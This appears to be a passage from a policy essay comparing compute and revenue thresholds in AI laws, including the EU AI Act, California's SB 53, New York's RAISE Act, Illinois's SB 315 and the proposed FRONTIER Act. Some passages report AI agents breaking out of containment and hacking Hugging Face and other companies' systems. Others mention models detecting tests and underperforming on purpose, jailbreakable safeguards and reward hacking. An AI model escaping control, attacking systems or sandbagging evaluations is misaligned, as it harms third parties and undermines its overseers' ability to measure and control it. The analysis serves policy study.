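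A provider can try to rebut the presumption by submitting arguments with its notification that the model's specific characteristics mean it "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the classification stands. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a company that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations while the leaders use 10^27 seems to have a decent argument. But many companies may soon be in that position, and it would be odd to treat all of them as exceptions.

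The Commission can designate models below the line on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. An annex lists what the Commission should consider: the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and the model's reach. The annex presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. A provider with new and detailed reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

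The Commission may raise or lower the 10^25 line by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. The Commission is not known to have proposed or adopted one, and the line remains where the Act set it in 2024.

A company that exceeds the one-third limit on modifications takes on duties that depend on the original model. If the original was an ordinary general-purpose model, those duties cover only the company's own changes, so it would, for instance, document the modification and summarise the new training data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the company becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model and must notify the Commission itself.

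Few companies are likely to reach the one-third threshold. Training Llama 3.1 405B took more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company modifying it would need more than 10^25 FLOP to reach a third, which is more than it takes to reach the European line from scratch. In the cases mentioned earlier, fine-tuning added at most about 14% to the original compute. The rule does not cover nearly any business that adapts a model, which was presumably the aim, but it also does not cover someone who removes a model's safeguards with a little fine-tuning.

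### The revoked order behind the American number

The 10^26 line began as an interim threshold in Executive Order 14110 of 2023. The order was aimed at "dual-use foundation models", which it defined in words, partly by their potential to pose serious risks to security or public health. It told the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or above the lower line already described for biological data. They also had to report computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second.

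The reports covered training plans, the protection and ownership of the model's parameters, and the results of safety tests. The order gave officials no power to hold back a model because of a report, and developers had no procedure for arguing that their models were harmless. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislature then adopted the order's compute threshold and its phrase "integer or floating-point operations".

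### Three states, one number

SB 53 has two tiers. Every developer above its 10^26 line must publish a short report when it releases a frontier model. The developer must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. It may not make false statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees who report a serious danger.

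SB 53's second tier covers developers that cross the compute threshold and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These companies must also publish and follow a safety framework, disclose their assessments of catastrophic risk, and send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to this tier, although frontier developers with less revenue also have duties under the law.

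New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a different test, based partly on whether a developer had spent more than $100 million on compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version uses the same two tiers. It is stricter than California's law in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties for large companies rise to $3 million for repeated violations. Large companies must register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

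Illinois's SB 315 also uses 10^26 and adds duties for large companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes the bill as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of whether developers comply with their safeguards, starting in 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI took part in negotiating it. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has called the approach "reverse federalism", on the theory that matching state laws could create a national standard before Congress does.

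Utah nearly joined them with HB 286, which combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a $500 million revenue tier, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill passed a House committee without dissent in 2026 but died in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote it, plans to reintroduce it.

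None of the three state laws has a counterpart to the European presumption. A developer can dispute the facts, for example by arguing that its total compute was below 10^26 or that its model is too narrow to be a foundation model, but showing that a covered model is safe does not exempt the developer. The thresholds are also harder to change. California's Department of Technology can recommend a change after its yearly review, but the legislature has to enact it.

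| Rule | Line | Form | What crossing it adds | How a developer can contest its status | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, lower level | 10^23, plus the ability to generate language, images or video | Standard with an indicative number | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Show that the model is too narrow | The Commission, by revising its guidelines |
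| AI Act, upper level | 10^25 | Second tier, with a rebuttable presumption | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk | The Commission, by delegated act |
| SB 53 (California) | 10^26, then $500 million in revenue | Bright line with a second tier | Release and incident reports; for large companies, a safety framework and risk reports | Dispute the facts | The legislature |
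| RAISE Act (New York) | 10^26, then $500 million in revenue | Bright line with a second tier | Much as in California, with faster incident reports and registration for large companies | Dispute the facts | The legislature |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | 10^26, then company size | Bright line with a second tier | Safeguards, with yearly outside audits from 2028 | Dispute the facts | The legislature |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | Standard with an interim bright line | Reports to the federal government | Dispute the facts | The Secretary of Commerce |

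The European threshold applies regardless of a company's size. If a company with $200 million in revenue trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^25 operations and offers it in Europe and America, it has the full set of systemic-risk duties to the Commission but none to the three states. If its next model takes 2 × 10^26 operations, its European duties stay the same, but in California it must publish a release report and report incidents. It still needs no safety framework there.

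### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal bill comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They released a 269-page discussion draft in June 2026. Its binding duties applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and had at least $500 million in yearly revenue (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). They then split the draft into separate bills. The rules on catastrophic risk became the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which was introduced on 23 July and has three tiers.

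The federal bill's first tier is a compute line at 10^26 operations. Its wording is close to that of California's SB 53, but SB 53 counts the compute a developer intends to use. The federal bill covers anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model but defines such a model as one that "was trained" above the line. A company halfway through a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations could therefore argue that it has no frontier model yet. A court might well reject this reading, because it would leave the words "initiated the training" with little effect.

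The other two tiers depend on a company's revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months, including its affiliates. A "large" developer has both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. A "very large" developer has both more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. A company's tier can change on the first day of any month.

Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, hire an outside auditor every year, and report every three months on the risks of internal use. They may not develop or operate a frontier model without registering and paying a fee.

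Very large developers must also hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization." The yearly auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, while the verification organization judges whether the framework is good enough and must report at least every six months. It applies a very vague standard, which is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill therefore uses precise numbers to decide which companies face this scrutiny but relies on expert judgment for the assessment itself.

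The bill's tiers depend on operations and dollars, but capability matters to the assessments and to the bill's strongest power. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, is therefore only partly right to describe the bill as setting duties according to what a system can do. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, that power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a frontier model after finding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Each violation could cost up to $10 million a day.

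This power would apply to every frontier developer, including one with hardly any revenue. But it would not cover a small company that trained an alarming model with 9 × 10^25 operations, however strong the evidence against it, because that is below the line. The summary describes this section as the only way any federal body could restrict a frontier model on such grounds, and it mentions no power to designate models below the line. It also lists no procedure for exempting a harmless model above the line.

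Under the bill, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by regulation, but not lower them. The official must choose the level that best captures the developers who present catastrophic risk, taking into account better algorithms and hardware, training costs and inflation. Falling costs and inflation are reasons to raise a threshold that would otherwise cover more and more companies. Better algorithms can be a reason to lower it, because they let a developer reach a dangerous capability with less compute. If dangerous models began to appear at 10^25, the Under Secretary could record this, but only Congress could lower the threshold.

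### The Senate draft

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different approach in September 2026. Their draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers to take reasonable precautions against harm. The Commerce Secretary could ask a company for proof and send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The negotiators also discussed giving federal courts a role in decisions to block unsafe models, and overriding some state laws.

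No compute or revenue threshold has appeared in the reporting on this draft, and Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable". On this evidence, the duty is a standard, similar to the negligence rule described earlier. The senators would still have to decide who owes it. Without a size limit, the duty would in principle apply to a university laboratory, though a court would require much less of the laboratory than of OpenAI.

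The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September, when Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election. The senators are not known to have released a text since.

### What has moved since October

The election changed the House bill's prospects more than any committee did. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two committees on the day it was introduced and that no further action had been recorded as of early September. Obernolte told an industry conference in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Democrats then won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026).

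Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported on 24 November that Obernolte still hopes to act before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. But the bill it describes would set up a federal centre for AI standards with $100 million a year, and the FRONTIER Act has no such provision. He may have meant the wider package, or a companion bill without the compute line. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January lapses and has to be reintroduced.

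Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte has not signed on to her changes. Her outline, published on 19 November, would expand independent verification and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that it would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. None of the reported changes would alter the 10^26 line.

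The July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. Under the November outline, state laws that protect the public more than the federal one would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July bill would make 10^26 the national threshold for these duties, while the November outline would probably make it a minimum level of coverage, so a state could start at 10^25. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, so the exact test for a more protective law is unknown.

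Technology companies dislike this version. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told a panel on 1 December that inconsistent state rules weigh most heavily on smaller businesses. His examples were age checks and differing definitions of AI products. The argument is weaker for frontier models at present, because the three states share one compute line and exclude nearly all small businesses. It would become stronger if the states chose different thresholds, or if their courts disagreed about which operations to count.

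Representative Pramila Jayapal has instead outlined a system of federal charters in which companies valued at $1 billion or more would need congressional approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to push for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Trump would have to sign a bill or Congress would have to override his veto, and in September he said existing powers over technology companies were enough.

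## Whether a fixed compute line picks out the right models

A line at 10^25 or 10^26 operations is useful only if the models above it are mostly the ones that need attention. Heim and Koessler make the fullest case that they are. They grant that compute is a poor measure of risk but argue that, in 2024, it was better than any other quantity for deciding which models officials should look at first. They give five main reasons: compute tracks capability, capability tracks risk, developers know the figure before training, outsiders can check it, and the cost of large runs keeps small actors below the line. Their case depends most on the link between compute and capability, which has also weakened the most since they wrote.

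### Compute and capability

The evidence for this link comes from scaling laws. Heim and Koessler add that a model's architecture and training algorithm affect its capabilities much less than the amount of compute does.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker concludes that compute thresholds, as governments were then using them, were shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Scaling laws predict a model's error rate, but they predict much less reliably which abilities will appear at which size. Small new models also often outperform much larger old ones.

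Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of thresholds and misdescribes the laws that use them. They accept that, as algorithms improve, the same capability takes less compute every year. But at any given moment, using less compute with the same algorithm produces a less capable model. They expect the link between compute and capability to weaken slowly, if at all.

Techniques that developers apply after pre-training make a fixed compute line less reliable. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, although they usually take little compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would perform like an unimproved one trained with 10^26. Heim and Koessler respond that every developer can use these techniques and that some work better on larger models,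 so larger models should stay ahead. They doubt that any technique will let a model skip several generations, but they suggest that regulators could leave a safety margin of about a factor of ten.

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that test this answer. Both concern pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of unfamiliar text before any later training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. He links the latest fall to powerful new skills in cybersecurity and mathematics. So over several years, models with lower pretraining loss have also been more capable.

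Over shorter periods they have come apart. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, compared the losses with scores on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of what models can do. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
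| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, and they scored 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 scored lower than both despite better pre-training. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Better data and algorithms reduce loss too, so it doesn't measure compute alone, but a compute line would probably have had the same problem. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, its larger predecessor. A line between the two would have caught the older model and could have missed the newer one. Heim and Koessler's answer depends on larger models being more capable than smaller ones from the same period, which wasn't the case here. Their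 advice to count only pre-training compute also looks worse than it did in 2024. Laws that count reinforcement learning will catch some of the gain, but only to the extent that it takes a lot of compute.

The lull in pre-training may have been temporary. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that a run of 10^27 operations would have needed at least 200,000 chips, at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000 for all its work. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator thezvi finds little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and a large improvement since. If the biggest runs again produce the most capable models, a compute line will identify them more accurately.

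A threshold based on training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses to answer. A model with 100 billion active parameters takes about 2 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens. If it reasons through a million tokens before it answers, it takes 2 × 10^17. The second answer may be much better, but the model's training compute is the same. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), policy analyst Dean Ball and legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan cite the shift towards reasoning as part of their case against compute triggers, and propose that the law focus on the company instead.

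A fixed line would miss a smaller model that becomes dangerous only when it reasons for a long time. A defender of the line can answer that officials could test models with a large inference budget, but that works only for models that have crossed the line.

### Capability and risk

Heim and Koessler give two reasons to expect risk to rise with a model's capability. People can misuse a more capable model for more dangerous purposes, and they will use it more widely and rely on it more, which makes its failures more harmful.

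A model that helps hackers may help defenders more. The danger also depends on how many malicious people want to use the model and how well hospitals, banks and governments cope with attacks. Counting operations measures none of these factors, and testing the model measures little of them.

A model's risk also depends on its safeguards. A model with moderate skills and weak safeguards can be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses to help. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below 10^26, although tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than comparable American models.

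Larger models may even behave better. According to IT之家, Anthropic's recent system cards (the safety documents it publishes with its models) include an automated misalignment score, where lower is better. The scores are 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, its smallest current model, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan warns that this trend is harder to interpret because models have become better at noticing when someone is testing them. A badly behaved small model also usually has less power to do harm. Heim and Koessler had already allowed that larger models might behave better but have more power to do harm, and thought nobody had the data to say which effect was stronger.

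Defenders of a fixed compute line mainly argue for limiting what depends on it. In their view, rules on discrimination in hiring should depend on how an employer uses a model, and rules on copyright should apply to models of every size. Courts should also be able to hold developers liable for harm regardless of training compute, in cases like the one California's attorney general brought against OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents. With these other rules in place, a compute line only has to pick out models that could cause harm on a very large scale.

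This defence is convincing for harmless models above the line, because their developers complete some paperwork and then face no further scrutiny. It is weaker for dangerous models below the line, because nobody gets a second chance to catch them. When the line is used as a filter, its misses therefore matter more than its false alarms.

### Knowing the figure early and checking it

Developers can estimate how much compute a training run will use before it begins, but forecasts of capability remain unreliable. Heim and Koessler value the early estimate because it allows precautions during training, such as protecting a large run against theft.

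AI agents that broke out of testing environments and attacked other companies' systems alarmed California's government in 2026, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). A rule that applied only once a company released a model would come too late for this kind of harm.

The developer knows early how much compute it plans to use. If most of a model's improvement comes from later reinforcement learning, a forecast of total compute does little to predict that improvement. A company might also plan a run of 5 × 10^25 operations and decide months later to extend it. Laws can deal with such changes by requiring the developer to update its estimate, as the European Commission does.

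Heim and Koessler also argue that outsiders can check compute without seeing the model. A cloud provider's records of chip use, for example, reveal nothing about the customer's algorithms. To verify a capability, an inspector needs access to the model and the skill to test it, and a developer can choose favorable tests or train the model to do badly when tested. A developer that uses less compute to avoid a line usually gets a weaker model, but one that makes its model fail a test deliberately may lose nothing.

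Outsiders, who lack the records an inspector could check, can be far off when they estimate training compute. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov recalls estimating that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. After the company disclosed more in December 2026, he considered a figure four times lower, which would put the models below the American line instead of above it.

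### Sparing small actors

The cost of compute keeps most small developers well below the thresholds, but that cost falls as chips improve. Heim and Koessler report that the compute a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips. At that rate, a training run of 10^26, which they estimate costs $70 million, would cost $7 million in about seven years. A university might then reach the threshold with an ordinary grant, although its model would be no more dangerous than one trained with the same compute today.

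Seven years is a long time in this field, which weakens the objection that a fixed line will soon burden small developers. Rising budgets will probably bring more developers over the line before falling prices do. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to SB 53, attributes "scope creep" to heavy investment as well as better hardware, and points to the law's yearly review as the safeguard.

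A high line can also unintentionally exempt large developers. Compute measures how much calculation went into training, so a rich company with efficient methods can stay under a line that a less efficient rival exceeds.

### Frontier models under the American line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that outsiders had overestimated how much compute the company's models take. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, he said most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 operations, and some with far less. Nesov quotes the post as saying that these models include "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities".

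The post names no models and gives no counting method. According to backslashN, a later clarification said that the figure included reinforcement learning and other post-training. It is still unclear how to count synthetic data, distillation and merged models, which can determine whether a model falls above or below a line. Nesov guesses that some Opus models between 4.5 and 4.8 are below 10^26, and that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 are above it, but Anthropic has not confirmed this.

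The statement is also hard to reconcile with the 10^27 that press reports gave for leading models in the same period. Both could be true if the largest runs use 10^27 while other models near the frontier use a tenth of that or less. Anthropic has a reason to publicise its number because it wants a line at 10^25. McCandlish conceded that disclosure would help competitors, and said the lower line might affect Anthropic more than most developers because it trains more efficiently. A company that wanted only to escape regulation would be unlikely to argue this way, but an outside audit of the count would be better evidence than the company's own statement.

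If the statement is accurate, it is the clearest evidence so far that the US compute threshold misses models it should cover. In 2024, Heim and Koessler described 10^26 operations as a threshold above the frontier, meant for a future generation of models with abilities nobody could predict. Developers have now built much of that generation with less compute than the threshold.

The missed models matter less legally than their number suggests. Under California's law, one model trained with more than 10^26 operations makes Anthropic a frontier developer, and its revenue then makes it subject to the duties for large companies. It would still not have to produce a release report for a Claude model below the threshold. A company would have no duties under the law if all its models were below the threshold, however capable they were.

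In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke out of containment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 compute line alone had left this incident outside regulation, according to IT之家.

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom released on 18 November, also treats the Hugging Face attack as evidence of a gap in California's rules. But the report attributes the gap to the narrow definition of an incident, and proposes extending disclosure to cases in which a company loses control of its AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). Under the present law, CalMatters reports, companies must disclose only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or "materialization of a catastrophic risk". A hack of a company's computers may involve none of these.

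The attack could have fallen outside California's law for either of two reasons. If OpenAI's model was above 10^26, the compute line was not the reason. If it was below, a broader definition of an incident would not have helped, because the reporting duty concerns frontier models. AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, and without OpenAI's figure outsiders cannot tell whether McCandlish's explanation is correct. The accounts of the California report do show that moving the compute line would not have been enough.

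The report also proposes cutting the deadline for reporting a critical incident from 15 days to 48 hours and having companies disclose the compute they use to automate AI research, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) promises baseline standards for "all AI companies". Taken literally, that phrase would set no size limit, and legislators would have to decide whether to add one.

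### Ageing in both directions

A fixed line becomes outdated in two ways. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so dangerous models can fall below it. Developers also train larger models over time, so more models cross it, including many that are no longer remarkable.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a set level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate it falls tenfold in about 27 months. A capability that needed 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order in October 2023 would have needed about 10^25 by January 2026, when SB 53 took effect with the same 10^26 threshold as the order. The estimate concerns how well models predict text, so it leaves out much of the gain from training them to reason.

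The pace may have increased since then. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research. If all of the acceleration came from algorithms improving at twice their earlier pace, the tenfold fall would take a little over a year.

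For the opposite problem, the best forecast is by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). They project the total compute that developers will devote to training and then divide it among models of different sizes, using the pattern of earlier years. Their 90% intervals for the end of 2028 are wide:

| Threshold | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | 103 to 306 models in total |
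| Above 10^26 | 45 to 148 models in total |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run to date | 14 to 16 new models a year (median forecasts, 2025 to 2028) |

They also expect the number of new models above each fixed line to rise every year. At both ends of the intervals, a line at 10^25 covers a little over twice as many models as one at 10^26. That difference is much smaller than one might expect from the tenfold gap in compute, which weakens the complaint that the lower line would overwhelm regulators. These figures also count models rather than companies, and one company may train a dozen models.

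McCandlish's statement gives some reason to expect fewer models above 10^26 than the forecast implies. Kumar and Manning assume that developers will keep dividing their compute much as before. If companies instead put more of it into experiments and inference, or get the same results from smaller runs, fewer models will exceed the line and more of the capable ones will fall below it.

As a fixed compute line becomes outdated, it may need to be lowered or raised. Heim and Koessler see a case for lowering it as algorithms improve. But better algorithms also put a given capability within reach of start-ups and universities, so a lower line would burden many more of them. There is also good reason to raise the line if research shows that the models just above it are harmless, or if society learns to cope with what they can do.

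Under the AI Act, the Commission must consider "increased hardware efficiency" when it amends the compute threshold. Heim and Koessler suspect that this reflects a misunderstanding, because cheaper chips change who can afford a training run of 10^25 operations but not what the resulting model can do. A regulator that raises the threshold for this reason reduces the burden on small developers but accepts more risk.

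### Ways to keep a line current

The simplest remedy is to have officials review the threshold on a schedule. California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer every year, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Officials can consider every reason to raise or lower the threshold, and developers know what it is until it changes.

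However, review is slow. California's legislature must still act after the department reports, while Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by almost two thirds in a year. Heim and Koessler thought the officials responsible for the American order should re-examine its line at least every couple of months.

Officials also need evidence to review. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, presents SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence about AI risks that can guide later policy. That evidence comes from the companies and models the law covers. If the line is too high, developers file no release reports for the models that would show that it is, and reviewers have to learn about those models from the press or from a post like McCandlish's.

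A threshold set relative to the largest model needs no review, because it moves when somebody trains a larger one. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a threshold would capture about 15 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which one agency could plausibly examine. Heim and Koessler read the AI Act as already supporting this approach. Because the Act compares a model with the most advanced ones and gives no date for the comparison, they infer that the Commission should move the 10^25 line as the frontier advances.

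But a relative threshold corrects only the crowding, and it makes the other problem worse. In the table below, the largest training run starts at 10^27 operations and quadruples each year, and the threshold is one tenth of the largest run. A hypothetical dangerous skill initially requires 10^26 operations, and that requirement halves every eight months.

| Year | Largest run | Relative threshold | Compute needed for the skill |
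|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 4 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^28 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 4.4 × 10^24 |

After two years, a developer could build a model with the skill using less than a hundredth of the compute at the relative threshold, or about an eighth of the compute at a threshold fixed at 10^26.

Whether a threshold should be set relative to the frontier depends on the danger. A model that can hack may be nearly harmless a year later if companies have used it to find and repair the flaws in their own software. A relative threshold suits this kind of danger because it keeps attention on the models that nobody has prepared for. It would be a mistake for pathogens, because a model that can help design one remains dangerous even when ten better models exist.

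A line tied to the largest training run also has practical drawbacks. Whoever sets it has to know how large that run was, which companies prefer to keep secret. A record run by one company would raise the line for everyone, so the duties attached to a rival's model could lapse overnight even though the model was no safer. A mistaken or exaggerated claim about a run's size would have the same effect. Heim and Koessler would let regulators override even a line that moves automatically.

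Another approach is to adjust the measurement for algorithmic progress. "Effective compute" counts how many operations a model would have needed with older algorithms. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations by methods three times as efficient as the reference would count as 9 × 10^25. But the result depends on which performance test defines efficiency, researchers have not agreed on one, and a regulator would need to see the developer's methods. Heim and Koessler therefore advise against using effective compute for regulation, but think companies can use it internally.

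Pachocki's proposal avoids some of this by measuring pretraining loss directly and basing shared safety standards on it. Loss reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms, which a count of operations misses. But thezvi points out that loss is hard to compare between companies, because their models divide text into tokens differently and learn from different data. Kaplan's figures support a more serious objection, since a limit on loss would have restrained GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. He adds that developers could manipulate the number once it had consequences, and that a limit on pretraining alone might push them towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, badly designed rewards can teach a model to raise its score in ways nobody intended.

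Kaplan would combine capability scores taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and auditors inside the companies. He would also have developers wait before using a new model internally to build its successor.

Capability tests come closest to measuring what the law is meant to control, and they can catch a small model with a dangerous skill. US Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, introduces a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of what a model can do. Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training their models on them and protects any dangerous information they may contain. But a secret test lacks much of what makes a numerical line attractive, because a developer cannot work out its own result in advance, and outside researchers cannot check whether the test measures the right thing or whether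 the government scored it fairly.

Keeping the questions secret does not stop a model from underperforming on purpose if it can tell that it is being tested. A model's failure on a test is also weak evidence that it is safe. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in the wording of a request can produce very different results, and that it is hard to prove a model lacks an ability. Better prompting or further training may bring out a skill that the first testers missed.

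For these reasons they would keep compute as the first filter and use capability tests to decide what happens next. They also suggest adding the number of users as a criterion, which would catch a modest-sized model that millions of people rely on. McCandlish's figures affect where the compute line should be set, but they don't overturn this plan. At the $200,000 per report assumed earlier, covering 306 models instead of 148 would cost developers about $32 million more in total, less than half of Heim and Koessler's estimate for the chips in a single run of 10^26. When a duty costs so little, a regulator can reasonably set the line low and examine many harmless models. Yearly outside audits or a ban would cost far more per model, so a low compute line would be a poor way to decide which developers face them.

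## Revenue, spending and investment as the test

A compute threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations can cover developers that could hardly afford yearly audits or outside evaluators. Many bills therefore add a financial threshold, and only developers above both take on the costly duties. The financial threshold may be based on the cost of a training run, a company's revenue or spending, or an investment, and each measure covers a different group of organisations.

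### What each sum measures

Lawmakers use money as a proxy for risk, ability to pay and influence. A developer that spends heavily on AI is more likely to build something dangerous, a rich company can afford to comply with the rules, and a company with many paying customers can hurt more people if its systems fail.

| Measure | Mainly a proxy for | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one training run | Risk | The cost falls as chips improve, but the model is no safer |
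| Yearly AI research spending | Risk, including from unreleased models | A wasteful laboratory looks more dangerous than an efficient one |
| Company revenue | Ability to pay | It includes sales that have nothing to do with AI, and ignores losses |
| AI-derived revenue | Influence | A free model earns nothing, however many people use it |
| Capital raised | Ability to pay before there are any sales | The company may have spent the money already |
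| Valuation | The influence investors expect a company to have | It swings with the market |
| An investment in another company | Help given to that company | A small investment can bring valuable expertise |

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047, proposes three questions about any such measure: when the figure becomes known, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can verify it. Revenue does well on the last two, because auditors already check it under established rules. But nobody knows a year's revenue until the year is over. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales jump from nothing to $1 billion in one year stays in the lower tier until January. Companies can budget research spending in advance, but they have more freedom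 to decide what counts as AI research.

### The cost of a training run

SB 1047 originally relied on compute alone. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, critics most often objected that the bill would cover far more than frontier models as compute became cheaper. The legislature responded by adding the $100 million cost test.

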